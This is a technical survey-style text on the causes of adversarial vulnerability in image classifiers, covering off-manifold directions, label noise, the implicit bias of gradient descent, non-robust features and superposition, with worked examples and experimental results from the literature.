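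The boundary is this close only in certain directions. Szegedy and colleagues fooled a small MNIST network with changes that had a Euclidean length of about 1.6 on average. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, even though its length was about 2.8. If the boundary near an image is roughly flat, only the part of the noise perpendicular to it matters. That part has a standard deviation of 0.1, so crossing a boundary 1.6 away would take a draw 16 standard deviations from the mean.

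### Directions in which the data do not vary

One explanation starts from the premise that natural data lie close to a surface of much lower dimension than the input space. The difference between the two dimensions is the surface's codimension. The training pairs lie on the surface, so they determine the classifier's outputs there but only weakly constrain them elsewhere, where an attacker is free to choose inputs.

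The argument is exact for a network's first layer if the surface is flat and passes through the origin. The gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden neuron's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so SGD can change those weights only in directions that the inputs span. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are black (0) in every image, so the weights on them get no gradient and keep their random starting values. These weights have no effect on the network's output for any training or test image, but an attacker who brightens the corners can use them to change the output.

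Suppose that CIFAR-10 images lay exactly in a 100-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional input space, leaving 2,972 dimensions perpendicular to it. A common initialisation gives each first-layer weight a variance of 2/3,072. Training could never change the part of a neuron's weights perpendicular to the subspace, which would have a length of about 1.4, compared with 0.26 for the initial part within the subspace. Melamed and colleagues (2023) proved that two-layer networks trained on data in a low-dimensional subspace can have adversarial examples (cited in Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026, *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*).

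Weight decay should largely fix this particular fault. It shrinks every weight a little at each step, and in the unused directions the loss gradient does nothing to reverse the shrinkage. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, the leftover part of the weights falls to under 1% of its starting length after 100,000 steps. Real images also lie at best on curved surfaces, which can extend in every direction of the input space, so training adjusts the weights in most directions to some extent. Theorems discussed below also show that an attack can succeed without leaving the span of the training inputs.

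A related account, boundary tilting, concerns directions in which the data vary only slightly. Suppose that nearly all positive examples lie at (3, 0.01) and nearly all negative ones at (−3, −0.01). The vertical line through the origin separates them at a distance of 3. Now add two atypical points, a positive one at (−1, 0.01) and a negative one at (1, −0.01). A straight boundary that classifies everything correctly must now give the second coordinate more than 100 times the weight of the first. The boundary therefore tilts until it is nearly horizontal, and the distance from every ordinary point to the boundary falls from 3 to less than 0.04.

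Logistic regression would eventually reach such a tilted boundary, because the points are linearly separable and the loss keeps falling until the model fits the two exceptions. A neural network can instead bend its boundary around those two points and leave the rest of the boundary where it was. Tilting therefore explains vulnerability in a deep network only if training favours nearly straight boundaries.

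There is some reason to suspect that training leaves the decision boundary close to the data, and a straight boundary can be closer than necessary even without atypical points. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) constructed data in small discs around points of a grid, with the positive and negative discs along two neighbouring diagonals. The best straight line passes 0.35 from the centres of the discs, while a staircase between them stays 0.5 away. The difference is modest, and the theorem guarantees only that 0.05% of inputs are vulnerable.

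### Mislabelled examples

Networks can fit wrong labels, as Zhang and colleagues showed by training them on random labels. A network that fits a frog image mislabelled "truck" must classify a region around that image as "truck", and any correctly labelled frog image near that region is close to a decision boundary.

Sanyal and colleagues proved that a few such errors can make a whole distribution vulnerable. Suppose that N balls of radius ρ, each containing inputs of only one class, together hold a share c₁ of the probability, and that each ball holds at least c₂/N. Someone draws m training examples and flips each label with probability q. If

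m ≥ (N / (q c₂)) · log(N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the training set perfectly has an adversarial error of at least c₁ under perturbations of size 2ρ. The adversarial error counts inputs that an attacker can push into an error, together with those that are wrong already. The proof is short. With this many examples, every ball probably contains at least one mislabelled training point, and no other point in the same ball is more than 2ρ from it.

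With a noise rate of 1%, δ = 0.05 and 100 equally likely balls that cover all the data, the condition requires about 76,000 examples. Each ball then contains about 760 examples, seven or eight of them mislabelled. That is enough to make every input in the distribution vulnerable, whatever kind of model fits the data.

The result is weaker if the balls must be large to hold enough probability, because 2ρ may then be far more than an attacker can use. The theorem also does not determine how large the regions of error are. Sanyal and colleagues point out that a classifier could follow the true labels everywhere except at the mislabelled points themselves, and an attacker would then have to hit one of those points exactly.

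In experiments on MNIST, Sanyal and colleagues found that when networks fitted every wrong label, adversarial error rose with the share of wrong labels. They also inspected the training images that adversarially trained networks misclassified on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that some were mislabelled in the original datasets. These networks also failed to fit some unusual images with correct labels, which may partly explain their lower accuracy on clean images. Wrong labels are not the only cause of adversarial error, because removing them does not make a network robust. Sanyal and colleagues state that practical classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised label noise alone would make them.

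### What gradient descent prefers

None of these accounts explains why training produces a boundary close to the data when the labels are correct and a more distant boundary is available. For some networks, the cause is implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

The central theorem is due to Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), and Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, restate it. It concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss with two classes. The network must be homogeneous, meaning that for some fixed L and every c > 0,

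f(x; cθ) = c^L f(x; θ).

A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, f(x) = Σ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ), has L = 2. Doubling all its weights and biases doubles each hidden value and each output weight, so the score quadruples.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor never changes the sign of a score. The decision boundary therefore depends only on the direction of θ, and its length affects only the size of the scores.
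2. Once the network classifies every training point correctly, longer weights mean larger margins and a lower loss. The loss never reaches zero, so the length of θ grows without limit.
3. At large margins, the loss on an example is close to exp(−margin), so the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient. With margins of 5 and 10, the first example counts 148 times as much as the second. After the scores have doubled, it counts 22,026 times as much.
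4. The direction of θ therefore keeps turning in ways that raise the smallest margin relative to the length of the weights.

In the limit, the direction converges to a stationary point of the maximum-margin problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training pair.

At a stationary point, the first-order (KKT) conditions for a minimum hold, though the point need not be even a local minimum. For a two-layer ReLU network, these conditions make the weights of each hidden neuron a weighted sum of training inputs:

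wⱼ = vⱼ · Σ λᵢ yᵢ aᵢⱼ xᵢ.

Here aᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active at xᵢ, 0 if it is inactive, and a value between 0 and 1 if xᵢ is exactly at the threshold. The coefficient λᵢ is never negative and is zero unless xᵢ has a margin of exactly 1.

### Why a large margin can go with a short distance

In a linear model without an offset, solving the maximum-margin problem also maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. The smallest margin is 1, so this distance is 1/‖w‖, which is greatest when ‖w‖ is smallest. In a network, ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector of all the parameters, which is a poor guide to how quickly the score changes as the input moves.

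An example from Vardi and colleagues shows the difference. It has 10,000 training points in 10,000 dimensions, where point i has the value 100 in coordinate i and 0 everywhere else. Any two points are about 141 apart. The first half have label +1 and the rest −1. All the networks below give every training point a margin of exactly 1. The squared lengths are the smallest that can be reached by rescaling each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights without changing the function.

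| Network | Squared length of the weights | Distance from a training point to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point, active only near that point | 20,004 | 50 |
| One neuron per point, with no offset | 200 | 1.41 |
| One neuron per class | 2.83 | 1 |

The robust network in the top row gives each neuron a negative offset, which keeps the neuron switched off at every point but its own. An attacker has to move a point by 50 before its own neuron switches off or any other switches on. Removing the offsets makes the parameter vector much shorter but leaves every point exactly at the threshold of 9,999 other neurons. An attacker can then take a positive point and raise each of the 5,000 coordinates belonging to negative points by 0.04, which moves the point by 2.83. Each negative neuron contributes −0.0004, and together they lower the score from 1 to −1.

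The network in the bottom row has a still smaller weight norm because it merges all the neurons of a class into one. Each merged neuron's weights point along the sum of the inputs in its class, so every coordinate affects the score at every training point. The maximum-margin problem favours merging because one neuron then provides the margin for 5,000 points.

### Vulnerability at every solution

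Vardi and colleagues proved that the example reflects a general pattern. Take m training points of length √d, and let p be the largest absolute inner product between two of them. Suppose that each class makes up at least a share c of the points, and that

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)),

which forces the points to be nearly orthogonal. Then for every two-layer ReLU network at a stationary point of the maximum-margin problem, there is a vector

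z = η · (y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ), of length at most a constant times √(d / (c²m)),

such that subtracting z changes the prediction at every positive training point and adding it changes the prediction at every negative one.

The formula for wⱼ shows why one vector works everywhere. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the inner product of wⱼ with the sum of the yᵢxᵢ has the same sign as vⱼ. Subtracting z therefore lowers the input to every neuron with positive vⱼ and raises the input to every neuron with negative vⱼ. Some of the neurons with negative vⱼ may be inactive at first, so part of z only brings them to their thresholds. The rest lowers the score by at least 2, because these neurons must respond strongly enough for the negative training points to have reached a margin of 1.

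A more robust solution exists for the same data. If the inner product of any two different training points is at most a·d in absolute value, for some a below 1, a network with one neuron per point can keep the boundary more than (1 − a)√d/4 from every training point. No classifier can keep it farther away than the order of √d, because the training points are only about that far apart. The distance at which the trained network is vulnerable is smaller by a factor that grows with √m, because each additional training point gives the attacker another direction in which the network responds.

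The result holds for any network width and any starting point from which training reaches a low enough loss. The vector z depends only on the data, which is consistent with observations that a single perturbation can fool a real network on many inputs and that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

At the dimension of CIFAR-10, d = 3,072, the bound on m allows 1,024 exactly orthogonal points but only about eight random ones. Vardi and colleagues therefore trained networks on much larger random sets, up to about 31,600 points in 1,000 dimensions. At least 92% of the points had margins within 10% of the smallest, and one perturbation much shorter than √d changed the predictions on all of those points. The results were nearly the same for networks with widths from 100 to 8,000 neurons. The networks were trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond the point where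 training normally stops.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result from single points to clusters, and from training inputs to new ones. The data come from k Gaussian clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and all examples in a cluster share a label. About k·(log d)² training examples are enough that, with high probability, every two-layer network at a stationary point classifies almost all new examples correctly, but a single vector of length about √(d/k) changes almost all of those predictions. A more robust network again exists, with one neuron per cluster and a boundary more than √d/8 from almost every example.

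If the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, also keeps its boundary at a distance of order √d. So in this setting the vulnerability comes from how the network is trained, not from the data or a shortage of examples. The same bias that produces good test accuracy also places the boundary close to the data.

### Feature averaging

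In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that gradient descent makes every neuron of a class point along the average of all the cluster centres in that class, which they call features (bottom row of the table). The network therefore cannot distinguish one positive cluster from another. An attacker can subtract a little of every positive centre and add a little of every negative one, and each of these small changes affects the score.

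Unlike the theorems about stationary points, this result describes ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps, but it needs stronger assumptions. The cluster centres must be exactly orthogonal, the initial weights very small and the output layer fixed. For k clusters, the dimension must also be at least of the order of k¹⁰, which is ten billion for ten clusters. The behaviour does not seem to need so many dimensions, because Li and colleagues observed it in simulations with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 training examples.

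If averaging is the problem, labels that separate the clusters should help. Li and colleagues proved that if a network is trained to predict each input's cluster, and its outputs are then combined into the two original classes, its decision boundary lies at a distance of order √d from the data, which is the best possible order. This result depends on the bias of gradient descent, since they also constructed a network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but is vulnerable to perturbations of order √(d/k).

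They then split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained one ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on the two group labels and another on the ten original labels. On the two-group task, the network trained with ten labels was more accurate under PGD attack. The same happened on MNIST, with digits grouped into odd and even. Sanyal and colleagues had found a similar gain from finer labels on CIFAR-100.

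### A different activation function

The bias towards averaging depends on the ReLU unit. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed a replacement in which a neuron with weights w responds with

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. For an input x of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ReLU response by the cosine of the angle between x and w, raised to the power p − 1, so a neuron responds weakly to inputs that are not closely aligned with w.

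Suppose a class has five clusters with orthogonal centres of length 1. A neuron of length 1 that points along their average has a cosine of 0.447 with each centre. With p = 1, its responses to the five centres add up to 2.24, compared with 1 for a neuron that points at a single centre. With p = 3, the averaged neuron's total falls to 0.45 while the single-centre neuron's stays at 1, so sharing a neuron between clusters no longer gives a larger total response.

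Min and Vidal proved that a classifier built from class averages fails under perturbations slightly longer than 1/√K, where K is the total number of clusters (0.1 for 100 clusters), while one built from individual centres with p ≥ 2 withstands perturbations up to almost 0.71. They conjectured, but did not prove, that training finds the first classifier when p = 1 and the second when p ≥ 3. To support the conjecture, they analysed the early phase of training on the exact centres and ran a simulation with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, where the neurons aligned as predicted. Li and colleagues later proved the ReLU case (p = 1) in their own setting. According to Smorodinsky and colleagues, Min and Vidal published a proof in 2025 that gradient flow with the new activation learns robust classifiers for clusters of this kind.

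The theory fits real images less well. When Min and Vidal trained networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, robust accuracy rose with p and clean accuracy improved slightly, but the neurons did not learn the individual digits. The gain therefore came from something other than the mechanism in the theory, perhaps from hidden layers that kept more distinct patterns apart. In practice, p also cannot be too large, because at very high values nearly all the responses and their gradients vanish.

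### How slowly the distance improves

Even where implicit bias leads to the best boundary, gradient descent may take a very long time to reach it. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a tiny network with one input, two ReLU neurons and two training points, a negative one at −1 and a positive one at 1. The best boundary is at 0, at distance 1 from both points. They proved that gradient descent converges to this boundary, but that for almost every initialisation, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point falls short of 1 by an amount that shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps.

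The boundary lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). As training proceeds, the numerator converges to a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only as log t. The weights grow slowly because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margins increase.

In an example calculated with very small steps, the weights start at 2.8 and −0.3 and both offsets start at zero. Time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The boundary starts at exactly 0, then moves towards the positive point because the two neurons learn at different rates. Its distance to that point falls from 1 to 0.80 by time 30. The distance then rises to 0.85 by time 1,000 and to 0.92 by time one million, which is 20 million steps at a step size of 0.05.

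Smorodinsky and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from random starting weights, of which 2,368 reached a low training loss. In about a tenth of those 2,368, the numerator settled at 1 or more, so getting within 0.01 of the best distance would take roughly 10⁴³ steps or more.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitive and argue that larger networks are unlikely to avoid it. They are probably right about the last few percent of distance, but the network in the calculation always had at least four fifths of the best possible distance, so it was never fragile. Slow convergence cannot explain why the boundary of an image classifier passes within 8/255 of almost every image. It is a better reason to doubt that longer training alone will make a network robust.

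### From two-layer theorems to practical networks

The maximum-margin theorem covers deep homogeneous networks, but the proofs of vulnerability apply only to two-class networks with one hidden layer. These proofs use the Euclidean norm for perturbations, whereas most tests on images use the infinity-norm. Many practical networks are also not homogeneous, for instance because they have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

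The data assumed in these results also differ greatly from image collections. The assumption of Frei and colleagues requires about 1.4 million input dimensions for two clusters if the noise within each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate, although 3,072 dimensions are enough for nine clusters if the noise is as small as 1/√d. The simulations suggest that these limits come largely from the methods of proof, but the simulations used artificial data with the same cluster structure.

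The evidence from CIFAR-10 is more direct but incomplete. Li and colleagues looked for averaged features in a network trained on the two groups of classes, but they retrained only the last two layers of a ResNet18 that had already learned from CIFAR-10. The network's internal features were probably already clustered by class, as the theory requires. Li and colleagues found averaging in the retrained layers. This shows that the mechanism can operate on top of a deep network, but not whether it operates in the earlier layers.

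Ordinary CIFAR-10 training also uses all ten labels, and the networks still have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255. If averaging is the main cause, it must occur among finer features within each class, such as different kinds of truck or different views of a frog, and nobody has labels for all of those.

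## Which features loss minimisation rewards

When mislabelled data or implicit bias causes the decision boundary to lie close to the data, the fault seems avoidable, because a more distant boundary exists and training does not find it. The boundary may also lie close to the data because the network uses patterns that predict the label well, on new images as much as on training images, but that a small change can reverse. Using these patterns makes the network more accurate, but an attacker can reverse them to cause errors.

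### Useful, robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) considers two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For example, f could measure how furry an image looks.

- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero.
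- A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst change δ in the perturbation set, so that E[ min y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ above zero.
- A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can push that second expectation below zero, which reverses the correlation.

In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the total. The simplest loss is −y times the total. Adding one unit of weight to a feature then lowers the expected loss by exactly E[ y·f(x) ], whatever an attacker could do to the feature. The argument that follows has four steps:

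1. ERM lowers the loss by using any feature that predicts the label, and the loss contains no term for what happens under attack.
2. Real data contain features that predict the label well but that small changes can reverse.
3. Training gives some of these features substantial weight.
4. An attacker can therefore make the network err by reversing them, even if the network has fitted no noise and does well on new data.

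The formula for the loss settles the first step. Whether images contain such features, and whether networks use them, are questions for experiment.

### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

An example adapted from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how much ERM can gain from non-robust features. The labels +1 and −1 are equally common. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. Each of 100 weak features is 0.3 times the label, plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1.

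A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 61.8% of the time. Averaging all 100 keeps the mean at 0.3 times the label but cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.1. The average therefore has the wrong sign only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations, so its sign matches the label's 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.6 can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.3 to −0.3 times the label, so their average is right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.4 at worst, which leaves its sign unchanged.

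| Feature (scaled to variance 1) | Correlation with the label | Correlation under attack | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 0.90 | 0.30 | 95% | 95% |
| One weak feature | 0.29 | −0.29 | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| Average of the 100 weak features | 0.95 | −0.95 | 99.87% | 0.13% |

A linear model that minimises the expected cross-entropy uses every feature, with a weight of 2.94 on the strong feature and 0.6 on each weak one. Its accuracy is 99.95% on clean inputs and 0.24% under attack. Overfitting does not explain this drop, and more training data would not prevent it, because the weights already minimise the expected loss over the whole distribution. No classifier for this distribution is both highly accurate and robust, though other distributions may allow one.

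Tsipras and colleagues proved a similar result for a support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss. Suppose there are d weak features, each with a mean of at least 4/√d times the label. If the strong feature is right at most 97.5% of the time, minimising the expected loss gives more than 99% accuracy on clean inputs and less than 1% under attack. They also trained linear classifiers on MNIST, where ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label. A classifier restricted to the better-correlated pixels was robust without training on any attacks. Adding the weaker pixels back raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

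A single, strongly predictive coordinate can be a non-robust feature. Suppose that one coordinate has mean equal to the label and standard deviation 0.5, while another has mean 0.1 times the label and standard deviation 0.02. The second predicts the label far better, since its mean is five standard deviations from zero and the first's is only two. With independent Gaussian noise, the best classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, so the weights are in the ratio 4 to 250. The boundary then lies only 0.12 from the centre of each class, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses the first coordinate alone. Ilyas and colleagues analysed Gaussian classes of this kind and traced the vulnerability to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The effect of a change on the classifier depends on its size relative to the natural variation of the data in that direction,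 while a Euclidean limit on the attacker allows changes of the same size in every direction.

### Training on filtered images

To test the argument on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They took a network trained adversarially, that is, on inputs generated by an attack, and treated the activations of its last hidden layer as the robust features. For each training image x, they picked another image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent until the network's activations nearly matched those for x. They then gave the altered image the label of x. Features that the network ignores should keep roughly the values they had in the random image, so they no longer predict the label.

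A network trained on the filtered images without any attacks reached 85.4% clean accuracy on the original test set and had some robust accuracy, though less than the network that supplied the features. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the filtering with the activations of a network trained without attacks. Training on those images gave 82.3% clean accuracy and almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used for filtering, so the filtered images did more than encode one network's weights.

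If the same training procedure yields a fragile network from one dataset and a more robust one from another, the procedure alone cannot explain the fragility. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) draw this conclusion about SGD, particular architectures and other standard components in *Discussion and Author Responses*. These components could still have an implicit bias that does harm only on some kinds of data.

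This robustness now looks doubtful. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, rebuilt the filtered datasets and tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack in the infinity-norm. The networks trained on robust features had only limited robustness. Filtering apparently made the images less favourable to fragile solutions but did not isolate features that are safe to learn from.

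### Training on images with the wrong labels

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. For each training image, they chose a target class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and relabelled the image with it. To a person, a frog relabelled "horse" still looks like a frog, so the whole dataset appears mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with the true labels.

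| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the network had learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real images. With random targets, though, part of the gain may come from robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label, but the attack moves every image 0.1 towards its new label, which creates a correlation of 0.1. A network could learn the cat-or-dog feature from this weak correlation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed at least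 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to this leakage of robust features.

Fixing the target for each class solves this problem. If every cat gets the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat", the same feature has a correlation of −1 with the new labels, and the attack can raise it only to −0.9. A network that relied on this feature would label every real cat a dog. The 43.7% in the bottom row must therefore come mostly from non-robust features, and it is the best evidence that networks use them even when visible features also predict the training labels.

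### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Adversarial perturbations can also be made so that they contain nothing a new network can use. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked one ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 while keeping ten others, trained from different random starts, correct on the same image. Each step of the attack lowered the sum of the first network's loss on the target class and the other networks' average loss on the true class. A pattern that all the networks use cannot lower both losses, so the attack has to exploit peculiarities of the first network.

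Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed targets, relabelling each class as the next one in the list. The perturbations had the usual infinity-norm limit of 8/255. In the last column of the table, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the new label.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | True-label accuracy after training on the examples | Shifted-label accuracy after training on the examples |
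|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

After training on Nakkiran's examples, a network learned the visible content of the images and attached it to the shifted labels, as a person would. Adversarial examples without generalising features therefore exist in large numbers, though PGD tends to find ones that do have such features. In the PGD row, too, the network learned more from the visible content, scoring 40.4% on the shifted labels and 23.7% on the true ones, which weakens the claim that networks prefer non-robust features. Under a Euclidean limit of 2.5 the order reversed, with 33.2% on the true labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones, so the preference depends on how the attacker makes the perturbations.

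Nakkiran also built a dataset in which no direction is intrinsically fragile. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values are near −1 or +1, so a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and changes of 0.01 per pixel were then enough to alter its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. The fully trained network was fragile because it had fitted the wrong labels, as in the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues.

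Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results and replied that they had never meant to exclude such "bugs". They make a narrower claim, which fits the evidence, that removing every bug would still leave the vulnerability that comes from useful, non-robust features.

The definitions are less secure. Nakkiran calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real data. On MNIST, for example, one could take any robust feature and add 1,000 times the brightness of a corner pixel that is always black. The new feature is equally useful, but an attacker can reverse it by brightening that pixel. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions allow such constructions, but point out that these cannot explain the results of the experiment with fixed targets. An attack would reverse only the useless part of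 the feature, so a network trained on the altered images would associate the useful part with the wrong label.

Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features are useful in general. They trained networks on the filtered datasets with self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, and then fitted a linear classifier to the networks' activations. One of the methods, contrastive learning, teaches a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same image. On CIFAR-10, it reached 79% of its normal accuracy with robust features and 43% with non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 78% and 7%, whereas supervised training on the non-robust features still reached 65% of its normal accuracy.

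Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. Their robust features also came from a supervised network but were useful to the other methods, so the source of the features cannot fully explain the difference in usefulness between the two kinds. The argument about ERM still holds, because it requires only that non-robust features lower the supervised loss. The result counts against the stronger view that non-robust features are properties of the images that any good learner would find.

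### More features than dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues explain why a network would use fragile patterns, but not how it represents them internally. An account based on superposition assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A feature is any property the network encodes, whether or not it predicts the label. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can represent many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

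The cost is interference. Let feature i have strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, where vᵢ has length 1. The layer's activations are then h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, and reading off feature j gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + (the sum of aᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ) over all i ≠ j).

If 100 directions are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the inner product between two of them typically has a magnitude of about 0.2. A normal input that activates three other features at strength 0.5 changes the reading of feature j by about 0.17, and a negative offset before a ReLU can suppress an error of that size. An attacker can change all 99 other features by 0.05, choosing the signs so that the effects add up to 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99. Feature j then appears fully present when it is absent. The change has a Euclidean length of only 0.50, half the length needed to change feature j directly.

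Many small changes add up here, as they did with the hundred weak features. Those features all carried information about the label, but interfering features may be unrelated to the feature they disturb, which could explain why perturbations look like noise to people. Feature averaging also makes many small changes add up, but in that case the network has merged features that it could have kept separate.

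Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the account by intervening in both directions. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. A network represents more features when they are rarer, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition through the data. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature appeared from 10% to 100% of inputs, and attacked them with changes 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for an attack that targets one output feature at a time. It dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so that activating one feature could only suppress the other.

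To test the reverse, Gorton and Lewis trained the toy networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, which reduced superposition. In one pair they compared closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

Nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis looked for indirect evidence in ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. They fitted sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, as expected if fewer features overlapped. But adversarial training might also simplify the activations by discarding information, which would make reconstruction easier whether or not the remaining features overlap less. PGD raised the number of active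 autoencoder features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied classification rather than reconstruction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the true label is the class with the most total evidence. They can therefore recompute the true label after an attack to check that the attack fooled the network without changing the label. The network compresses the evidence for k classes into m dimensions with a matrix W, then scores each class c with a vector w_c.

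To raise class t above class s, the attacker tries to increase (w_t − w_s)·Wδ. Under a Euclidean limit, the best δ points along Wᵀ(w_t − w_s). This δ also changes the scores of unrelated classes, in proportion to how far their directions overlap with w_t − w_s. PGD attacks closely matched the predicted direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the network is linear, so the predicted direction is just the gradient of the difference between the two scores, which PGD should closely follow.

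Removing the superposition is a better test. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks produced an adversarial example at any size they tried. When they kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily. Superposition is therefore sufficient to make the network vulnerable in this setting.

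It is not necessary in general, as Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge. In an example from Tsipras and colleagues, a small attack defeats a linear classifier even though the classifier combines its features into a single score and never has to recover them separately.

It is unclear how much superposition matters in ordinary image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer before the class scores. They measured how well the overlap between class directions predicted an attack's effect on classes other than its source and target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but accuracy on unattacked images was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16.

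Without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So weight decay, which should remove leftover weights in directions where the data do not vary, may increase interference elsewhere. These correlations describe the pattern of successful attacks and do not measure how many attacks succeed.

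### Why robust training reduces superposition

Gorton and Lewis showed that adversarial training reduces superposition but left the reason open. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer to fit into the same space. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, adversarial training led to more dropped features at each of the four sparsity levels tested. Elimadi then built data with 30 strong features, scaled by 6, to represent robust features, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2, to represent non-robust features. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, while the ordinary networks dropped none at the two highest levels.

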